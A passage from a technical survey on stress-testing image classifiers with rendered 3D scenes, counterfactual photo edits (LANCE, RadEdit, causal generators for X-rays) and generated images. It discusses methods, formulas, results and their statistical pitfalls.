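To check whether the rendering caused the failures, the researchers counted the categories that a ResNet-101 never recognised under any setting, and found only three. They concluded that where the network recognised a category at least once, its other failures were probably due to the changed settings. This criterion is weak because it includes locomotives, which the network classified with only 0.31% accuracy and may not recognise as 3D models at all.

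Comparing classifiers on the same images is safer. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet beats Swin on photographs, 84.3% to 83.6%, but scores lower than Swin on every axis, including backgrounds (26.6% against 42.0%). Accuracy on photographs had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy on any axis, but a test with so few classifiers could easily have missed one. The correlation for camera roll was substantial, at 0.61, with a p-value of 0.08.

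### ConvNeXt and Swin in a simulated kitchen

In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the effect of rendering from the comparison. Their Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset (NVD) has 272,000 images of 92 everyday objects in a kitchen, under 27 lighting conditions. They turned the object, shrank it to as little as a fifth of its size, moved the camera around or above it, or slid another object in front of it. They compared five pairs of Swin and ConvNeXt models, with the models in each pair closely matched in size and ImageNet accuracy. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters as ResNet-50 does.

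Every network did far worse on NVD than on photographs. The small ConvNeXt fell from 83.1% to 27.7% and its Swin twin from 83.2% to 22.1%. ConvNeXt was ahead in all five pairs, but that might only mean that it copes better with rendered images. Ruiz and colleagues therefore chose an easy reference setting $\tilde\theta$, such as an object at full size, and kept only the scenes that a network recognised there. They then measured how many it still recognised at another setting $\theta$:

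$$C(\theta)=\frac{\text{number of scenes correct at both }\tilde\theta\text{ and }\theta}{\text{number of scenes correct at }\tilde\theta}$$

A network's answer for a scene counts as correct if the right label is among its top five predictions. The score excludes objects that the network can't recognise even in an ideal view.

By this measure, ConvNeXt was better with unusual poses. Every version kept more of its correct answers than its Swin counterpart when the camera looked down from above, and the largest kept about 73% of them with the camera directly overhead. There were exceptions at lower camera angles, where the small ConvNeXt did very badly. ConvNeXt was also ahead on average when the object turned, and by more when the camera circled it. Circling also changes the light on the visible side, so part of that larger lead may come from lighting. For small objects, ConvNeXt was clearly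 better in three of the five pairs and about equal in the others. Swin was slightly better when another object blocked the view, most consistently when it blocked the most.

### Searching for failures

Rendering every combination of settings becomes impractical as the number of axes grows, so some tools search for failures instead. In 3DB, the user supplies 3D models, environments, a list of permitted changes and a rule for choosing which combinations to render. Users can also write their own changes. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that ResNet-18 was worse at recognising a mug when the inside was visible, and suspected that it relied on seeing coffee there. To test this, they wrote a change that filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network's prediction stayed the same across all mixtures for only 20.7% of viewpoints, and it was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when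 the mug contained coffee. One researcher went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

*LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controls Unreal Engine 5 from Python and can deliberately produce unusual viewpoints, crowded scenes and heavy occlusion, where one object hides another. The engine records how much of each object is hidden, which is very hard to measure in a photograph. A language model can also furnish the rooms, though it sometimes makes objects collide.

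One case study searches for camera positions at which Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, fails. The program samples camera positions around an object from a normal distribution and compares each predicted outline with the true one. It then shifts the distribution towards positions where the two overlap least. This finds failures even for common objects in simple surroundings. But a search for the worst view can't show how often a model fails, so a tester who wants to measure a drop in accuracy should set the viewpoints in advance.

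### Blaming the background

According to *PUG*, when a classifier recognises the elephant on the road but not in the museum, one can "rigorously" attribute the failure to the background. This is largely right within the rendered world.

Changing the background can change several things at once. In 3DB, each environment also lights the object, so moving a mug from a field to a kitchen changes its shading. Scenery can also block the view of the object, and the Meta researchers did not filter their datasets for this, although they describe PUG: Animals as very clean. Even when the scenery itself affects accuracy, the reason may not be obvious. Leclerc and colleagues put a mug in 408 environments and found that ResNet-18 recognised it best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, where mugs are much more common. Accuracy was generally lower on backgrounds with more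 edges, so the problem was probably clutter rather than an unfamiliar setting. A tester who saw only that accuracy varied with the background might have blamed unfamiliar settings.

The elephant is also a single 3D model, and another elephant might give a different result. In 3DB, even with an easy pose and a white background, ResNet-18 recognised the rendered baseball every time but the bowl only 17.5% of the time. On ImageNet photographs, it was better at bowls (84%) than at baseballs (66%). Accuracy on one 3D bowl is evidently a poor guide to accuracy on bowls in general. PUG: ImageNet has nearly five 3D models per category on average, and it would help to report how much accuracy varies between them.

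Rendering every object against every background produces combinations that never occur outside a test, such as a white shark in a library or an orca in a restaurant. A plain average counts these as much as a camel in a desert. Misclassifying the shark is a real error, but it hardly matters in use. Since every image comes with its settings, testers can leave such combinations out or give them less weight.

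### Whether comparisons survive the gap

Rendered images can look unrealistic and still give valid comparisons between settings, as long as the rendered look lowers accuracy equally in each. If it lowers accuracy by 20 points both on the road and in the museum, subtracting one accuracy from the other removes its effect. But the loss may differ between settings. A rendered mug that is barely recognisable at full size may become unrecognisable when shrunk slightly, while a photographed mug would remain recognisable, so the measured drop in accuracy would be too large.

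Ruiz and colleagues' measure removes outright failures at the reference setting, but not these near misses. It also scores each network on a different set of scenes, so a network that recognises few objects at the reference setting is tested only on those that are easy for it. That matters little for the largest networks, which had the right label in their top five for 90.5% (Swin) and 93.8% (ConvNeXt) of full-sized objects, but it could matter more for weaker ones. Ratios can also mislead when a network is trained on synthetic images and tested on real ones. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026), a constant guess about an object's pose did only 7.3 times worse on one set of real images than the trained network did on synthetic ones, so a modest ratio can hide a large gap.

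Some evidence suggests that comparisons made with rendered images remain valid despite their artificial look. When Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned networks on the simulated objects, rotation still caused similar failures, so the unfamiliar look of the renderings was not the main cause. Swin's advantage under occlusion also appeared when they removed random patches from real ImageNet photographs. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) used only objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when they were upright. Accuracy still dropped by 14.5% to 45.5% across 38 networks when the objects were rotated, even though the upright images were also rendered.

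Another approach is to make the images more realistic and see whether the results change. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) did this for models that control robots, using real backgrounds and adjusted textures. The results changed little, and Magma still outperformed OpenVLA and π0. However, three models are too few to show that rankings generally stay the same when images are made more realistic.

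The most direct evidence that results on rendered images carry over to real photographs comes from 3DB. Leclerc and colleagues obtained 3D models of a real studio and of objects they could place in it. For each object, they picked five rendered scenes that ResNet-18 got right and five that it got wrong, then rebuilt the scenes by hand and photographed them. ResNet-18's success or failure on the photograph matched its result on the rendering in 85% of cases. If the two sets of results were unrelated, about 50% would have matched, because half the chosen renderings were failures.

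The researchers had chosen the two groups of scenes to differ by 100 points in the rendered images. With 85% agreement between the renders and the photographs, the groups differed by 70 points in the photographs. Some shrinkage is normal when a tester picks the best and worst cases, so the drop doesn't measure the rendering gap alone. The match was poorer for metallic objects such as the hammer and drill, whose reflections are hard to model. The experiment covered only one classifier and one room, and the researchers had adjusted the textures by hand to make them more realistic.

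The size of the gap also depends on what the tester measures. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) trained detectors for industrial parts on synthetic images. The detectors scored about 4 to 7 points lower on real images by a lenient standard for locating the part, but 14 to 16 points lower by a stricter one. Rendered tests may therefore be more reliable for measuring whether a model finds an object than for measuring how precisely the model locates it.

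### Axes that suit rendering

Rendering works best when the property being tested corresponds to a number in the scene description, such as viewpoint, size, the strength of a lamp or how much of an object is hidden. *BEHAVIOR Vision Suite* (Ge, Tang et al., 2024) varies five such properties continuously, including how far a door or drawer is open. Each video clip changes one property of a scene, so a tester can find the point at which a model stops recognising the object, which would be very laborious to do with a camera.

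Fog is manageable if the program knows how far away everything is. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, add it to existing pictures without building the whole scene. If $R(x)$ is the clear image at pixel $x$, $d(x)$ the distance, $A$ the colour of the fog and $\beta$ its thickness, the foggy image is

$$I(x)=R(x)\,e^{-\beta d(x)}+A\left(1-e^{-\beta d(x)}\right)$$

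With $\beta$ at 0.1 per metre, about 61% of the light from an object 5 metres away gets through, but only 5% from one at 30 metres.

3D Common Corruptions has 20 corruptions, most of which use distances from the camera or a mesh of the scene. They include camera-motion blur that affects near objects more than far ones, and added lamps that cast shadows. For ImageNet photographs, a separate network estimates the distances. In a test on scenes with known distances, a model's errors on images corrupted using estimated distances had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on images corrupted using the true distances. The suite is also another check on training methods that do well on ImageNet-C. For example, adding AugMix to DeepAugment helped much more on ImageNet-C than on the 3D suite.

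This halfway method can still introduce artifacts. Moving the camera exposes areas that the original photograph doesn't show, and the program has to fill them in. Kar and colleagues also checked their focus effects only against images made with Adobe After Effects, a professional editing program. The model's errors on the two sets of images had a correlation of 0.80, but because both sets are synthetic, this is weaker evidence than agreement with real photographs would be.

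Snow is harder because settled snow covers surfaces and changes outlines, so each object would need a new shape at each severity. Falling flakes are fairly simple to add. PUG includes a snowy landscape among its backgrounds but leaves weather as an axis for future work, and *LychSim* lists settings for fog and rain.

The supply of 3D models also limits what testers can study. PUG: ImageNet covers 151 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and includes none of its more than a hundred dog breeds. Ruiz and colleagues found suitable 3D models for even fewer categories, then dropped iPods and paintbrushes because all the networks recognised them poorly. Dropping them keeps objects with a large rendering gap from dominating the results, but it also leaves only the categories where rendering works best. To repeat the dog-sled test in a 3D engine, a tester would need convincing models of huskies and schnauzers,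 in harness and running through snow.

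## Editing real images to change one property

A photograph of a dog sled already contains the harness, snow and running dogs that a tester would otherwise have to model in a 3D engine, so the tester only needs to change the dogs' breed. Changing the breed alone is difficult because the generator redraws the whole picture and may alter the sled or the driver too.

### From a caption to an edited photograph

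LANCE, the method that Prabhu and colleagues used for the dog sled, makes each change in a caption first, since it is much easier to alter one thing in a sentence than in a grid of pixels. A captioning model called BLIP-2 describes the photograph in at least 20 words. A language model then changes one element of the description:

- Subject: the huskies become schnauzers.
- Object: a hockey puck rests on a marble table instead of a wooden one.
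- Adjective: the puck becomes large or rustic.
- Background: the puck is now in a busy arena, or outside in a thunderstorm.
- Domain: the photograph becomes a painting, a sketch or a sculpture.

The researchers fine-tuned the language model, LLaMA-7B, on about 600 example edits from GPT-3.5. A filter discards a new caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the category label. This catches edits such as turning a dog into a cat when the label is "dog".

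Stable Diffusion then redraws the photograph to match the new caption. From the caption alone, it would produce an unrelated picture, so LANCE uses prompt-to-prompt. During denoising, the generator's cross-attention maps show which region of the picture each word affects. Prompt-to-prompt saves these maps for the original caption and reuses them for the edited one, so the schnauzers appear where the huskies were. It also reuses self-attention maps, which link regions of the picture to one another, for a fraction $f$ of the denoising steps. A high $f$ preserves the layout, but large changes such as new weather require a low $f$, so LANCE tries six values between 0.4 and 0.9.

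To choose among the results, it uses CLIP, which turns both images and text into vectors. Let $\Delta I$ be the difference between the vectors of the edited and original images, and $\Delta T$ the difference between the vectors of the two captions. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s=\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}$$

A high score means that the picture changed in the same direction as the caption. LANCE discards images that score below 0.2, as well as any that match the old caption better than the new one. (The LANCE paper prints the score as one minus this cosine, which would keep the worst edits if a programmer took it literally. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, apply the same threshold to the cosine itself, which is presumably what LANCE does too.)

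### Finding the noise behind a photograph

Prompt-to-prompt was designed for images that the generator made, where the starting noise is known. A photograph has no starting noise, so the tester has to find noise from which the generator would produce it, a step called inversion.

LANCE begins with DDIM, a version of denoising that adds no fresh randomness. One step takes the latent $z_k$ at noise level $k$ to the slightly cleaner $z_{k-1}$:

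$$z_{k-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{k-1}}\left(\frac{z_k-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}}\right)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{k-1}}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise the network predicts in $z_k$, and $\bar\alpha_k$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the noise increases. The fraction in brackets estimates the clean latent, and the last term adds back the amount of noise that belongs at level $k-1$. Because nothing in the rule is random, the program can run it backwards, from the encoded photograph $z_0$ to a noisy latent $z_K$. LANCE uses 50 steps.

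The backward run is only approximate, because each step needs a noise prediction for a latent that the program hasn't computed yet and has to use the current one instead. The way generators follow prompts then magnifies the errors. In classifier-free guidance, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the caption $c$ and once with an empty caption $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$:

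$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing)+w\left[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\right]$$

LANCE sets $w$ to 7.5. Inverting a photograph with weak guidance and then generating with strong guidance produces a noticeably different picture.

Null-text inversion corrects this by adjusting the empty caption. To the network, an empty caption is just a list of numbers, called an embedding, and those numbers can take other values. The program keeps the latents from the weakly guided inversion as targets. Then, at each step of the strongly guided run, it tunes the embedding so that the step lands as close as possible to the target:

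$$\min_{\varnothing_k}\left\lVert z_{k-1}-S_{k-1}(\hat z_k,\varnothing_k,c)\right\rVert_2^2$$

In this objective, $z_{k-1}$ is the target latent, $\hat z_k$ is the latent the guided run has reached, $\varnothing_k$ is the empty-caption embedding for step $k$, $c$ is the original caption, and $S_{k-1}$ is one guided DDIM step. The bars and exponent denote squared distance. The optimization changes only $\varnothing_k$ and leaves the generator unchanged. The edit then starts from the same noise and uses the tuned embeddings, with the new caption in place of $c$.

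This process is slow. Sivakumar and colleagues ran the released code and measured 19.35 minutes per image, compared with 1.68 minutes for three rounds of their own method, which generates new pictures and needs no inversion. They also found that LANCE's edits often left the photograph looking much the same, which is a drawback for finding hard images but can help isolate one cause.

Inversion also involves a trade-off between making the edit and preserving the original. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) compared brain-scan edits made with and without inversion. The edits changed the size of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. They achieved 82.1% of the requested change with inversion and 46.8% without it. But inversion moved the scans about twice as far from the originals before any edit, and it failed outright on 15 of 273 people.

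### What the edits did to four classifiers

Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on the 15 categories of Hard ImageNet, such as dog sleds, hockey pucks and howler monkeys, for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on the surroundings. Each category has 50 photographs, and 781 edited images passed the filters. For comparison, the researchers made a second edited set by replacing a random word in each caption, and a reconstructed set by passing photographs through the generator with no edit.

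| Test images | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-B (%) | ConvNeXt (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.42 | 56.25 |
| Reconstructed | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.24 | 55.90 |
| Random word edits | 78.81 | 81.91 | 85.79 | 50.13 |
| LANCE edits | 74.01 | 79.00 | 81.18 | 48.27 |

The LANCE edits lowered accuracy by between 4.2 points (ConvNeXt) and 8.0 points (CLIP). The random edits did less harm, and ConvNeXt scored slightly higher on them, probably by chance, since the sets are small. Reconstruction barely changed accuracy, so the generator's processing doesn't seem to explain the drops by itself. Drops for ordinary ImageNet categories might well be smaller, since the researchers chose these 15 for their misleading surroundings.

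Background edits had the largest effect, followed by domain edits. This ranking uses the average absolute change in the model's confidence in the correct label, $|p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x')|$, so an edit that raises confidence counts as much as one that lowers it. The ranking therefore measures instability and doesn't show which edits cause the most errors. Background edits also tend to need a low $f$, which gives the generator more freedom to redraw the rest of the photograph, and this may explain some of their larger effect.

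Prabhu and colleagues also grouped similar edits within each category to look for consistent weaknesses. ResNet-50 was sensitive to the background colour around howler monkeys and to whether a picture of sunglasses was a photograph. When they turned photographs into paintings throughout the dataset, ResNet-50's accuracy fell in every category except baseball player.

### Photographs that count more than once

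The accuracy figures come from a formula that compares two averages. Let $a(M(x),y)$ be 1 if model $M$ gives image $x$ its correct label $y$, and 0 otherwise. With $T$ as the set of original photographs, $T'$ as the set of edited ones, and $|T|$ and $|T'|$ as the number of images in each,

$$\Delta\mathrm{acc}=\frac{1}{|T'|}\sum_{(x',y)\in T'}a(M(x'),y)-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T}a(M(x),y)$$

The accuracy drop is therefore $-\Delta\mathrm{acc}$.

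The formula ignores which edit came from which photograph. If three edits of a photograph survive the filters, that photograph counts three times in the average over edits and once in the average over originals. Suppose a model gets the first of two photographs right and the second wrong, and no edit changes its answer. If one edit of the first photograph and three edits of the second survive, accuracy is 50% on the originals and 25% on the edits. The formula then gives a loss of 25 points, which comes entirely from the unequal number of surviving edits.

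LANCE's edits are unevenly spread. Many more survived for swimming caps than for hockey pucks, and the swimming-cap edits were among the hardest for every model. The accuracies in the "Original" row also appear to be based on 576 photographs rather than 750. One of them, 85.42%, is 492 out of 576, and no whole number of correct answers out of 750 gives that figure. The other percentages in that row also fit 576. The researchers may have left out photographs with no surviving edit, which would be sensible, but 781 edits can't be divided evenly among 576 photographs, so some photographs count more than others in the edited set.

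The remedy is to average within each photograph first. If photograph $x_i$ has $m_i$ surviving edits $x'_{i1},\dots,x'_{im_i}$, and $n$ photographs have at least one,

$$\text{drop}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(M(x_i),y_i)-\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}a(M(x'_{ij}),y_i)\right]$$

In the example with two photographs, this gives zero, as it should.

### Changing the scanner and keeping the patient

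Captions work for dog breeds but poorly for attributes that people rarely put into words, such as the make of a scanner or the exact volume of a ventricle. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that text-based editors ignored continuous values and often changed unrelated attributes together. Researchers in medical imaging have therefore turned to structural causal models. Such a model lists a set of variables and gives a rule for how each one depends on its causes. For an image $x$, the rule is

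$$x=f(\mathrm{pa},u)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}$ stands for the parents, the recorded attributes that directly affect how the image looks, and $u$ stands for everything else, such as the shape of this patient's ribs and heart. In a deep structural causal model, $f$ is a neural network.

A counterfactual then takes three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction. The program infers $u$ from the real scan and its recorded attributes. It replaces one attribute, for example the scanner type. Then it computes the image again with the new attribute $\widetilde{\mathrm{pa}}$ and the old $u$:

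$$\tilde x=f(\widetilde{\mathrm{pa}},u)$$

Stammel and colleagues at Imperial College London built $f$ as a hierarchical variational autoencoder, which describes an image with latent variables at several levels of detail. They trained one on a collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays and another on a collection of more than 290,000 mammogram images. The encoder infers a scan's latents, the program switches the scanner type or the recorded sex, and the decoder redraws the scan from the same latents. On chest X-rays, the resulting changes in performance were fairly close to those on real scans from the other manufacturer.

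Training the generator required each image's scanner type and, for the X-rays, the patient's recorded sex, but no diagnoses. This is useful for a hospital that has plenty of images from a new scanner but no doctor with time to label them. However, the training data included images from the target scanners, so the method can't predict how a classifier will perform on images from a scanner that wasn't in that data.

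### What the causal model takes for granted

One assumption is that the causal graph, the diagram of which variable affects which, is correct. Stammel and colleagues assume that scanner type and recorded sex each affect the X-ray and have no causal link to each other. Their graph leaves out disease, but in their test data about 6.1% of the Philips X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 2.0% of those from the other manufacturer. Without disease in the graph, nothing in it prevents a generator trained on such data from learning that Philips images contain more signs of pneumonia, and adding faint ones when it switches a healthy patient to Philips. The image would then no longer match its label, and the tester would blame the scanner for the resulting errors. There is no evidence that this happened, and with so few cases the effect may be small.

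The graph also determines what else should change with the edited attribute. In *Causal-Adapter*, making a person older can also change their beard and hairline, because the graph has arrows from age to both. An editor without a graph would ideally change only the signs of age. Testing how a classifier will perform on older people requires the other changes too, but a tester who suspects that the classifier relies on beards needs to hold the beard fixed.

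The other assumption is identifiability, which means that the data and the graph together determine a single counterfactual for each image. Often they don't. Imagine that scans differ only in brightness, with an average of 0 on scanner A, an average of 1 on scanner B, and the same bell-shaped spread on both. One model could convert A to B by adding 1 to the brightness $x$, and another could replace $x$ with $1-x$. Both reproduce the distribution of brightness in real B scans, but the first changes a brightness of 0.5 to 1.5 and the second leaves it at 0.5. If disease makes scans brighter, the second model makes sick patients look healthy and healthy ones look sick. Checking the edited images as a group wouldn't reveal the error. Scanning the same patient on both machines at the same moment would, but hospitals rarely do this. Researchers have to rule out such models by restricting the form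 of $f$.

Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions may fail in practice. They interpret their edits of recorded sex only as a test of sensitivity to anything in the image associated with sex, which may include shortcuts as well as anatomy.

### Detecting a shortcut with swapped X-ray views

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used a causal generator called RadCF to detect shortcut learning, where a classifier relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. Their cue was the view, the direction in which X-rays pass through the chest. This is either back to front, usually with the patient standing, or front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand. Patients with an effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, are more likely to have the front-to-back view, so a classifier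 could learn to use that view as evidence of fluid.

RadCF uses flow matching, in which a network learns the velocity $v$ that carries an image's latent $z_0$ along a path to pure noise. To make a counterfactual, the program follows the flow to the noise end with the real attributes and comes back with the changed ones:

$$u=z_0+\int_0^1 v(z_t,t,\mathrm{pa})\,dt,\qquad \tilde z_0=u-\int_0^1 v(z_t,t,\widetilde{\mathrm{pa}})\,dt$$

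In principle, the mapping from the latent to noise can be reversed exactly. This recovers only the latent, so any detail the encoder discarded cannot be recovered.

The researchers trained effusion classifiers at ten levels of bias, from no artificial link between view and effusion to a very strong one. They then swapped the view of each test X-ray and counted how often the classifier changed its effusion prediction. The rate rose from 11% with no bias to 47% at the highest level. On real images, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier separates sick from healthy patients, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten, so ordinary testing revealed little of the problem.

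Even the classifier with no artificial bias changed its answer in 11% of cases, perhaps because of some natural bias in the data, or because the generator had altered the fluid along with the view. When Xing and colleagues checked RadCF's view swaps, separate classifiers recognised the new view in 99.6% of images but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Mistakes by those classifiers explain part of the gap. A single classifier's rate is therefore hard to interpret. The increase from 11% to 47% is much better evidence, because the same generator supplied the images for all ten classifiers.

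Other generators had different weaknesses. A hierarchical variational autoencoder, the type that Stammel and colleagues use, produced the requested effusion status in 99.1% of cases, but the patient's recorded sex remained recognisable in only 77.1%. A diffusion model preserved sex in 97.7% of cases but produced the requested effusion status in only 33.8%. RadCF produced the requested status in 65.9% of cases and preserved sex in 96.8%.

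Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using generators at all, because that explains one black box with another. They study counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change that flips a classifier's answer. Their method copies pixel values from images already classified as diseased, so no generator can affect the result. This suits their purpose, since the altered image doesn't have to be medically plausible. A stress test, however, starts with a realistic change chosen in advance, and it is hard to see how copied pixel values could turn one scanner's image into another's. Their objection to generators still applies to the interpretation of any single edited image.

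### Marking what may change and what must stay

Pérez-García and colleagues tried LANCE's approach on chest X-rays. When they used it to erase a pneumothorax (a pocket of air that makes the lung collapse), the generator also erased the chest drain used to treat it. The two usually appear together in the training data, so the generator had learned to treat them as one thing. As a result, the edited images couldn't test whether a classifier relies on the drain instead of the pneumothorax.

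Their method, RadEdit, uses two masks, which are maps of the image with 1 inside a region and 0 outside. The edit mask $m_{\text{edit}}$ covers the pneumothorax and the keep mask $m_{\text{keep}}$ covers the drain. At each denoising step, the program applies the prompt only inside the edit mask, with strong guidance, and then restores the original inside the keep mask:

$$\epsilon_k=m_{\text{edit}}\odot\tilde\epsilon_k+(1-m_{\text{edit}})\odot\epsilon_k(\varnothing)$$

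$$z_{k-1}\leftarrow m_{\text{keep}}\odot\hat z_{k-1}+(1-m_{\text{keep}})\odot z_{k-1}$$

Here $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication, $\tilde\epsilon_k$ is the guided noise prediction, and $\hat z_{k-1}$ is the noisy version of the original image. Areas outside both masks can change slightly, which avoids a visible seam around the edit.

RadEdit also inverts the image differently from LANCE. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), DDIM inversion reduces an image to a single noisy latent, while edit-friendly DDPM inversion, which RadEdit uses, also stores the noise needed at each step to reconstruct the image. The stored noise helps to preserve the anatomy. Pérez-García and colleagues measured this by adding fluid to healthy lungs and checking how closely a good segmentation model's lung outlines still matched the originals. The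 overlap, where 100 is perfect, was 95.5 on the real images, 93.9 after RadEdit's edits and 80.1 after LANCE's. It was only 86.2 when RadEdit used DDIM inversion, so RadEdit's masks alone aren't enough to preserve the anatomy.

The researchers used the method to test biased and less biased classifiers for COVID-19 and pneumothorax. The biased COVID-19 classifier had learned from positive cases from one source and negative cases from another, so it could succeed by recognising where an X-ray came from. For the biased pneumothorax classifier, almost all the training images with a drain also showed the disease. The less biased classifiers learned from more suitable data. RadEdit edited the test images to remove the disease but keep the misleading cue.

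| Disease | Classifier | Accuracy on real test images (%) | Accuracy on edited images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Biased | 99.1 | 5.5 |
| COVID-19 | Less biased | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Pneumothorax | Biased | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Pneumothorax | Less biased | 93.7 | 81.7 |

The biased COVID-19 classifier still labeled more than nine out of ten edited images "COVID-19". Signs of the disease left behind by poor editing probably don't explain this, because the less biased classifier should have detected them too. But that classifier's score is weaker evidence than it seems. The real test sets contain both sick and healthy patients, while the edited sets contain only images without the disease, so a classifier that labeled everyone healthy would score 100% on them. A fairer baseline would be accuracy on real images without the disease. For pneumothorax, the real test set had only 16 such images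 with a drain, which is why the researchers made more than 600.

Masks usually come from a doctor who outlines each region by hand. DiffEdit, an earlier method, predicts its own mask, but that mask often missed part of the pneumothorax and included the drain. Masks also can't help with changes that affect the whole image, such as the patient's age or the angle of the X-ray. Because the keep mask is applied to latents, the decoder still redraws the "kept" region and can leave low-level traces in it.

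Edits that move outlines cause a further problem for segmentation tests because they also change the correct answer. Pérez-García and colleagues couldn't test an enlarged heart for this reason. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) does change the geometry of objects, and uses a second segmentation model to find harmful regions and leave them out of the scoring.

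*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) uses masks to erase an object from a scene and fill the gap, leaving the things that usually appear with it, then asks a vision-language model whether the erased object is there. A model that relies on context will answer yes. To correct for the effects of editing, the study also asks about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image and subtracts the error rate on that question from the error rate for the erased object. This largely cancels out the effect of any editing damage that makes the model answer yes to everything.

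### Editors that follow instructions

Recent stress tests mostly use editors that take an image and a plain-language instruction, such as "replace the strings with a solid surface". The tester no longer has to caption the original image, invert it or tune $f$. Current editors of this kind include FLUX.2, Google's Gemini image models (Nano Banana) and Alibaba's Qwen-Image.

They are also far faster. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used Qwen-Image-3.0 to make counterfactual images for training, and obtained 4,396 images from 5,079 attempts in about 17 hours, for 643 yuan. Each image took roughly 14 seconds, compared with LANCE's 19 minutes, and cost roughly 0.15 yuan, or about two US cents.

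*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) used such editors to test whether vision-language models' explanations reflect what their answers are based on. One model recognised a tennis racket and gave its strings as the reason. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings. Across 300 image-question pairs, the six models' answers and explanations were both consistent with the edited image in only 44% to 60% of cases. Some edits are supposed to change the correct answer, so these figures don't measure an accuracy drop in the usual sense.

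The choice of editor made little difference to the scores. When one language model planned the edits and judged the answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.61 on edits by Gemini 3 Pro Image and 0.60 on edits by FLUX.2 Max. When a different language model did both jobs, the scores were 0.53 and 0.54. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), the first version of the study, also found little difference between editors from the previous generation. If one editor's artifacts had caused many of the failures, the scores for the two editors would probably have differed more, although both editors could share the same flaw.

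Instruction-following editors still change things that the tester wanted to keep. Ding and colleagues accepted an edit even if up to 30% of the area outside the target region had changed, which is a generous allowance for a picture that is meant to differ in one property. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SABRE*, found a way to confine the damage when they repaired defects in their test images. They cut out a patch $P$ around the defect, sent only that patch to the editor, and blended the result $\tilde P$ back in with a soft-edged mask $A$:

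$$P^\star=A\odot\tilde P+(1-A)\odot P$$

Pixels outside the patch stay unchanged, which RadEdit's keep mask can't guarantee. In comparisons, people preferred the repairs to whole-image edits by editors of the same family. The technique would suit tests that change one object, but not tests that change the weather.

The best editors are also harder to examine. On the tests in *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), closed models such as GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and Nano Banana 2 scored well above the open ones. Testers who can use a model only through a company's servers can't run its autoencoder separately to see how encoding and decoding change a photograph. The company may also update or withdraw the model, and then nobody can recreate the test images. If the testers have saved and published the images, others can still use them.

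Faster editing has also made it practical to choose each edit based on the last result. LANCE generates its edits without using the tested model's answers. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues gave a language model tools to generate and edit images, test a vision model on them and revise its hypothesis about what that model relies on. This agent usually settled on an explanation after two to four rounds. It concluded that a CLIP model recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that YOLOv8, trained to detect objects for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The agent checks each conclusion on newly generated pictures with and without the suspected cue. These pictures have no originals to compare with, so the pedestrians in those without a crosswalk may differ in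 other ways too.

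## Generating new test images from text and controlling their difficulty

Editing can only change scenes that someone has photographed. A generator can also make a picture from a prompt alone, so a tester can ask for a bench in a swimming pool or a backpack in a wheat field. These pictures have no original photographs, so the tester has to compare them with something else.

### A baseline that is also generated

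To measure how snow affects a classifier, a tester can generate pictures from "a photo of a dog in the snow" and compare accuracy on them with accuracy on pictures that the same generator makes from "a photo of a dog". As with rendered images, anything that lowers accuracy equally in both sets cancels out. Accuracy on ImageNet's dog photographs would be the wrong baseline, because the generator's dogs may also differ from ImageNet's in breed, pose and low-level traces.

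This works only if the generated baseline resembles the original dataset. Stable Diffusion's empty plates are a poor baseline, because ResNet-50 does so badly on them that grass could hardly lower its accuracy further. Vendrow and colleagues therefore learned a new "word" for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories with a technique called textual inversion. Textual inversion leaves the generator unchanged and looks for the word vector $v_c$ that best helps it to denoise the training photographs of category $c$:

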